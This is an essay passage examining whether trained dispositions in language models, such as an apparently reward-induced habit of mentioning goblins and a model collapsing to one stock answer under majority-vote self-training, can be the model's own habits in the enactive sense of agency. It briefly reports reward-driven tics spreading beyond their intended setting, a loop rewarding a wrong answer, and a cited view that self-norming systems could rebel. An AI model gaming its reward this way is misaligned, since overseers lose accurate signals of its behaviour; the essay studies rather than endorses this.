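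Edited outputs might still carry traces of the habit. This could happen through subliminal learning, or more simply because training on playful, nerdy prose may lead a model to mention goblins even when the prose doesn't. A fifth run could reuse outputs from a model that had never received the Nerdy reward. If that run produced fewer goblins than the run with neither cause, that would suggest the edited outputs carried such traces.

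OpenAI does not seem to have published such an experiment, or a count of how often its later models mention goblins. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. They note that OpenAI's September document on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and Luna gives goals and selected examples but no general rate of tics.

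They also propose a way to measure tics that would work for the goblin mentions. It measures the share of responses that contain a given expression and the share in which a reader judges it out of place. A goblin in an answer about folklore would count only towards the first. Publishing both figures for the models before and after GPT-5.5 would show whether the habit outlasted the reward that encouraged it.

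## Whether such a loop makes a disposition the system's own

Suppose OpenAI found that mentions of goblins held steady only when the models' own mentions stayed in the training data. The habit would then depend on being exercised, but it would still be unclear whether it belonged to ChatGPT the way overusing "basically" belongs to a person. Enactive philosophers link a habit's sustaining itself to its belonging to someone, because they think self-sustaining habits are part of what makes people agents. But two philosophers in this tradition have argued that language models are not agents, partly because a model does not make itself what it is.

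### Three conditions of agency

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) starts from a definition of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. The definition sets three conditions, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all of them.

*Individuality* requires a system to produce itself, or at least sustain itself, and so mark itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism makes its own parts and the membrane around them. *Normativity* requires the system's norms to come from what it needs in order to continue. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of how it is built. *Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the source of what it does, adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings according to its norms. When a nurse does everything for a hospital patient, he gets what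 he needs through the nurse's actions rather than his own.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. People build models, power them and keep them running. They write that a model is "not the product of its own activity" and "not even directly affected by it". Its goals come from a loss function, the penalty that training reduces, and it does not risk falling apart if it performs badly. It also does nothing until prompted. They grant that a model's earlier text shapes its later text, and that, when developers add memory, planning and tools, this gives the model somewhat more control over what happens.

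They don't think this makes models trivial. They call models "interlocutor automata", systems that can hold a conversation and carry out long tasks without supervision but do not set their own norms. Human writing is full of purposes, so a model trained on it produces text with the structure of purposeful action, but in their view the model has no purpose of its own in producing it.

### Is a model the product of its own activity?

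The claim about activity is right for a model in ordinary use, whose weights stay the same no matter what it writes. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes.

However, the same paper describes several kinds of recursive training. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the developers then train it on the revised answers. Here the model's activity does change its weights, but only because someone feeds the answers back. Barandiaran and Almendros do not return to these methods when they apply the individuality condition.

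How much of a model comes from its own activity depends on the method. STaR restarted every round from GPT-J, so nearly everything the final model could do came from human text. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned only from games against itself, so its skill at Go came largely from its own play. An enactive philosopher could reply that a bacterium builds the machinery it uses to build itself, while AlphaGo Zero's games did not build its search procedure or its chips.

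That is true, but human habits would fail the same test. Nail-biting strengthens some synapses without creating the biological rules by which synapses strengthen. Barandiaran and Almendros apply a weaker form of the individuality condition to human behaviour, and a self-sustaining network of habits can meet this weaker form. A trained disposition should therefore be compared with a habit rather than with metabolism.

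One can combine enactive work on habits with machine-learning work on training loops to argue that a disposition can maintain itself. In a training loop, the weights produce the disposition, and outputs that show it shape the next weights, so the weights and the disposition can sustain each other, as a habit and its mechanism do. Under majority voting, a weakened disposition can recover without outside data that favours it.

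If this is right, at least some trained dispositions could sustain themselves much as the simulated robot's habits do. It doesn't follow that they belong to the model, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

### Developers start and stop the loop

A person's habits strengthen without anyone's help, whereas a training loop runs only until its developer stops it. One reply is that autonomy doesn't require self-sufficiency. Segundo-Ortin points out that living things have to interact with the world to preserve their autonomy. Habits also depend on their surroundings. In *Attention is all they need*, González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2024) give the example of a smoker who has a daughter and can then rarely smoke at home, which may break up the habit over time.

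Other people can also arrange those surroundings deliberately. González de la Torre and his co-authors focus mainly on digital platforms, whose designers set out to create habits. A notification prompts the user to open the app, the next video plays automatically, and the user is more likely to keep watching because only some videos are funny. The company collects data on what users do and adjusts the design to keep them there longer. González de la Torre and his co-authors still regard the resulting behaviour as a habit with its own conditions of persistence. If scrolling can be a person's habit while a company maintains the conditions for it, a developer's involvement does not automatically prevent a disposition from being the model's own.

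But a model's developer does more than a platform's designer. A platform influences when a person scrolls and what happens next, but the person's nervous system strengthens the habit. In a training loop, the developer's software strengthens the habit by collecting the outputs, computing the penalties and changing the weights. It seems reasonable to count that software as part of the system if the loop runs unattended, but then the habit belongs to the whole loop, not just the language model.

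This objection seems much stronger against the claim that the model is an agent than against the claim that the disposition sustains itself. A candle flame sustains itself even though someone lit it and can blow it out. Recursive training also does little to meet the condition of interactional asymmetry, because the model usually doesn't decide when to train or what to train on. Absolute Zero comes slightly closer to meeting it, since the model writes its own tasks, but people wrote the formula that determines which tasks earn a reward.

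### What is it that persists?

Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what counts as the system even in an ordinary chatbot. It could be the text as it passes through the network, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. A training loop adds more candidates: the disposition, a single model, a line of models, or the line together with its training software.

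If a developer trains a new model from scratch in every round, no single model keeps the disposition going. Each model just has it for as long as its file exists. The disposition continues across the line of models, but this looks more like inheritance than habit. A family might make the same soup for a century because every generation grows up eating it, without any one member keeping up the habit that long.

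One reply is that living things also replace their parts. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese explain that an organism's material is always changing while its organisation stays within certain limits. Replacing one set of weights with another therefore need not end the system's identity. But an organism's parts exist at the same time and maintain one another, whereas the second model in a chain may affect the fourth only through the text it generated.

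The reply works better for reinforcement learning, where one set of weights goes through many small updates and there is no obvious point at which a new model begins. Training on majority votes usually works this way. So in the kind of loop where a weakened disposition should be able to recover, it is also fairly easy to say what has the disposition.

We could instead treat the disposition itself as the unit that persists. This makes the unit clear, but it doesn't make the disposition the system's own. Barandiaran and Rama connect goals to the self-maintenance of a whole sensorimotor organisation. By that standard, a goblin habit that maintained only itself could persist in ChatGPT without serving any of ChatGPT's own goals.

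### The standard of success comes from outside

Barandiaran and Almendros consider a loss function entirely external to the system it trains. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* separates two forms of this objection. A system might be unable to evaluate its own behaviour, or it might be able to do so only by criteria that someone else imposed. According to the paper, language models lack both the ability and criteria of their own.

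Models that vote on their own answers do evaluate them, so the claim that models lack this ability is too strong. Early in training, the votes can be nearly as useful as an answer key. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never notices a mistake unless asked to check, but this is at best true of simpler systems, since they also report that developers now often build self-evaluation into reasoning models.

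The complaint about criteria is more serious. A defender of self-maintenance can reply that an imposed rule may not fix the standard the model is held to. In majority voting, people choose to reward agreement, but the model's own attempts determine which answer is rewarded. Even the ordinary −log *p* penalty works this way in a closed loop. The training text comes from the previous model, so the penalty, though written by the developer, measures how far the new model departs from the previous model's behaviour.

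This defence is awkward because a norm has to allow for mistakes. If the standard for a line of models is its own past behaviour, whatever one model gets wrong becomes correct for the next. The model that learned to give the same answer to almost every mathematics problem did almost perfectly by the only standard in its loop. Enactive philosophers can say that a habit fails when it stops sustaining itself, and a disposition can fail in that way too, but the stock answer was in no danger of doing so. Self-maintenance could at most give the model a norm of keeping its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

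A better defence is that a norm can start outside a system and become its own. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that agents can adopt outside norms in this way. Segundo-Ortin allows that a skill may develop under internal or external norms. In his example, a cook follows a recipe that calls for zucchini slices of a certain thickness. At first the cook cuts clumsily and doesn't notice the onion burning in the pan. With practice, cutting, watching and smelling become parts of one skill.

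A cook can make a recipe's standard his own even if someone else wrote the recipe. He might notice that a slice is too thick, slow down, and decide that the thickness doesn't matter in a soup. He has connected the standard to his other skills and aims, and can adjust it in light of them. A model trained with an answer key may similarly keep aiming for right answers after the key is gone. To show that it had made the norm its own, one would need evidence that the norm was similarly connected to the model's other skills and aims.

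### Something can be lost, but is anything at stake?

Model collapse does not by itself supply the precariousness that Barandiaran and Almendros find missing. Training loops often lose rare dispositions, and they can lose common ones when the data changes. But a thing can lose something without the loss mattering to it, as when a photograph fades in the sun.

The case is in some ways even weaker for a language model. When a bacterium's metabolism fails, the bacterium stops doing anything. The model with one stock answer still took in problems and produced text, and a computer could run it as easily as the original. The collapse mattered to the researchers because they wanted correct answers.

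One reply is that people also lose habits without dying. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese mention experiments on people with distorted vision, whose familiar ways of perceiving and moving broke down although their bodies were in no direct danger. Enactive philosophers take such cases to show that the coherence of a person's way of dealing with the world can be at stake even when survival is not. But this reply works because the people had many connected skills and could struggle to restore order among them, so the mere fact that a disposition can disappear doesn't show that anything is at stake.

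### Narrowing is compatible with habit

The loss of variety in many training loops doesn't necessarily mean that their dispositions are decaying or that they are unlike habits. A human addiction, for example, can sustain itself extremely well while making the rest of a person's life smaller.

Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe this shrinking in terms of "affordances", the possibilities for action that a person's surroundings offer. A nightclub that was once a place to dance, sing and meet people becomes a place to buy drugs. Spoons and straws become drug equipment, and old hobbies lose their appeal. They suggest that addicts are stuck in a stable but poor arrangement of habits. Relapse restores some sense of control, but only within this reduced way of life.

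They think two habits can conflict without either being bad. In one of their examples, a professional cellist named Alice also climbs mountains. Climbing may injure her hand and keep her from rehearsing, but it becomes a bad habit only if it regularly prevents her from doing other things her situation calls for.

Philosophers disagree about whether rigidity is what makes a habit bad. *The Aristotelian conception of habit and its contribution to human neuroscience* defines bad habits as rigid behaviours that a person can hardly control, and good ones as those that improve control. An experienced pianist, for instance, no longer has to think about fingering and can concentrate on interpretation. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese argue instead that dominance makes a habit bad, because keeping up a bad habit can take considerable creativity. A smoker on a long flight, for example, may find ingenious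 ways to avoid detection. They also cite the nineteenth-century philosopher Félix Ravaisson for the view that habits are plastic and leave room for change, so repetition need not end in rigidity.

The model with the stock answer resembles an addict in that a single behaviour took over situations that called for many different ones, and left the model with almost nothing to learn from that could have replaced that behaviour. But an addict uses other skills to protect the addiction, and is often frustrated at losing what it has displaced. The collapsed model did nothing to protect its stock answer, and there is no evidence that it had any competing aims to frustrate.

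Not all narrowing resembles addiction even this much. A rare disposition can disappear by chance, because a small batch happens to contain no examples of it, without the common dispositions suppressing it. Under majority voting, by contrast, a dominant answer does suppress other answers. One could tell these cases apart by editing the dominant disposition out of some of the training data. If the others recover, the dominant disposition was probably crowding them out.

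A system can also improve by learning from its own states. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe a simulated neural network that starts in a random state, settles into a stable one, and then slightly strengthens the connections that were active in it. After many repetitions, the network finds better solutions more easily, including some it has never visited. They speculate that psychedelic therapy may help some addicts through a similar disruption and resettling. The simulation shows that learning from one's own activity need not lead to a poor and narrow result, at least when something regularly disturbs the system. It doesn't show that a system can create its own standard, because the constraints of the original problem still define what counts as better.

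### Agency as a network of habits

Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran's *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), as summarised by Segundo-Ortin and by Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese, places agency in a whole network of habits and skills, and enactive philosophers do not usually claim that a single habit is an agent. The habits and skills enable and restrain one another, and the person's activity tends to preserve the network's coherence, which can involve changing some habits, combining others, or giving one up.

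This account explains why a habit can thrive while harming its bearer. According to González de la Torre and colleagues, a habit and the network need different conditions to persist, and these can conflict. The account also explains how a habit could sustain itself without belonging to an agent, as might happen if it came to control behaviour in a way that served only to perpetuate the habit.

The network must also be able to respond to danger before it is too late. The original enactive theory of life had only one norm, to keep producing oneself. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that this norm is too crude, because it only separates events that destroy the organism from events that don't. It cannot explain why a bacterium that is already surviving should swim towards more sugar, or why a footprint matters to a predator when it has no effect on the predator's metabolism.

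Di Paolo answered by adding *adaptivity*. An adaptive organism regulates itself by monitoring where it is heading, so it can tell a worsening situation from an improving one while both are still survivable. The predator can follow the footprint to food before it urgently needs to eat.

A language model's dispositions affect one another because they share the same weights. Rewarding a model for mentioning goblins under one system prompt made it mention them more elsewhere, and training on some mathematics problems can correct a model's answers to others. But these are mostly side effects, whereas in an enactive network of habits, a threat to one habit should lead others to adjust in ways that keep the whole network working.

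Researchers could test whether dispositions support one another by weakening one and then continuing to train the model without an answer key. Suppose a model usually checks its arithmetic, writes out its steps and estimates the answer in advance. Researchers would suppress the checking and see whether it returned, then repeat the experiment with the other two dispositions also suppressed. If checking returned only when the other two were intact, that would be some evidence that the three support one another. Researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that checking returned because of a built-in leaning, which the extra training to suppress the other two had damaged.

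Even that result would not show adaptivity, which requires the correction to respond to danger. Majority voting does not respond to danger, and no experiment has shown that Absolute Zero's reward for difficult tasks does.

### Does a norm need a living body?

Some enactive philosophers tie agency so closely to life that no training loop could produce it. In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Froese and Ziemke argue that AI researchers who want to model natural minds must take seriously agency's roots in living organisms. Their two requirements are adaptivity and "constitutive autonomy", which roughly means that the system brings about its own identity. On a strict reading of this tradition, only a living body can ground norms, because only a living thing will cease to exist unless it keeps acting. Nothing would then be good or bad for a model, even if its dispositions returned after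 every disturbance.

Others recognise several kinds of autonomy. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, defined a behavioural autonomy decoupled from the processes by which a body builds itself. *Autonomy and Enactivism* (2017) argues that philosophers have too often equated autonomy with biological self-production. Everyday habits give this view some support. People strongly prefer some ways of acting to others that are equally good for their survival, and they keep habits that harm them. Survival alone doesn't explain the norms in these cases.

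This more generous view still doesn't imply that a language model is an agent. The people in these examples are alive, and González de la Torre and colleagues describe the norms of habit as nested within the self-maintenance of a living thing. A norm might require a living body even if it isn't about survival. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of digital agency, but they think it would depend on how a system's processes are organised and that larger models would not be enough. They also suggest that the lack of agency may be a deliberate safety feature, since a system that can create its own norms can also rebel.

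Others doubt that self-maintenance is the right test. Chanet and Eubelen (2019), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents?*, argue that autonomy differs from behavioural self-maintenance and can sometimes violate it. Someone who gives up a lifelong habit on principle seems more autonomous as a result. If Chanet and Eubelen are right, a disposition that returns after every attempt to remove it might even be a sign that the system lacks autonomy, as a compulsion can be in a person.

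On the strict view, norms require a living body, so no result from a training loop can make a disposition the model's own, and experiments can only show how dispositions persist. On the more generous view, habits can have norms without metabolism, so experiments could help show whether a disposition is the model's own. A model that sometimes gave up one disposition to keep the others working together would then be a better candidate for an agent than one whose dispositions always came back, so stability would be the wrong thing to look for.
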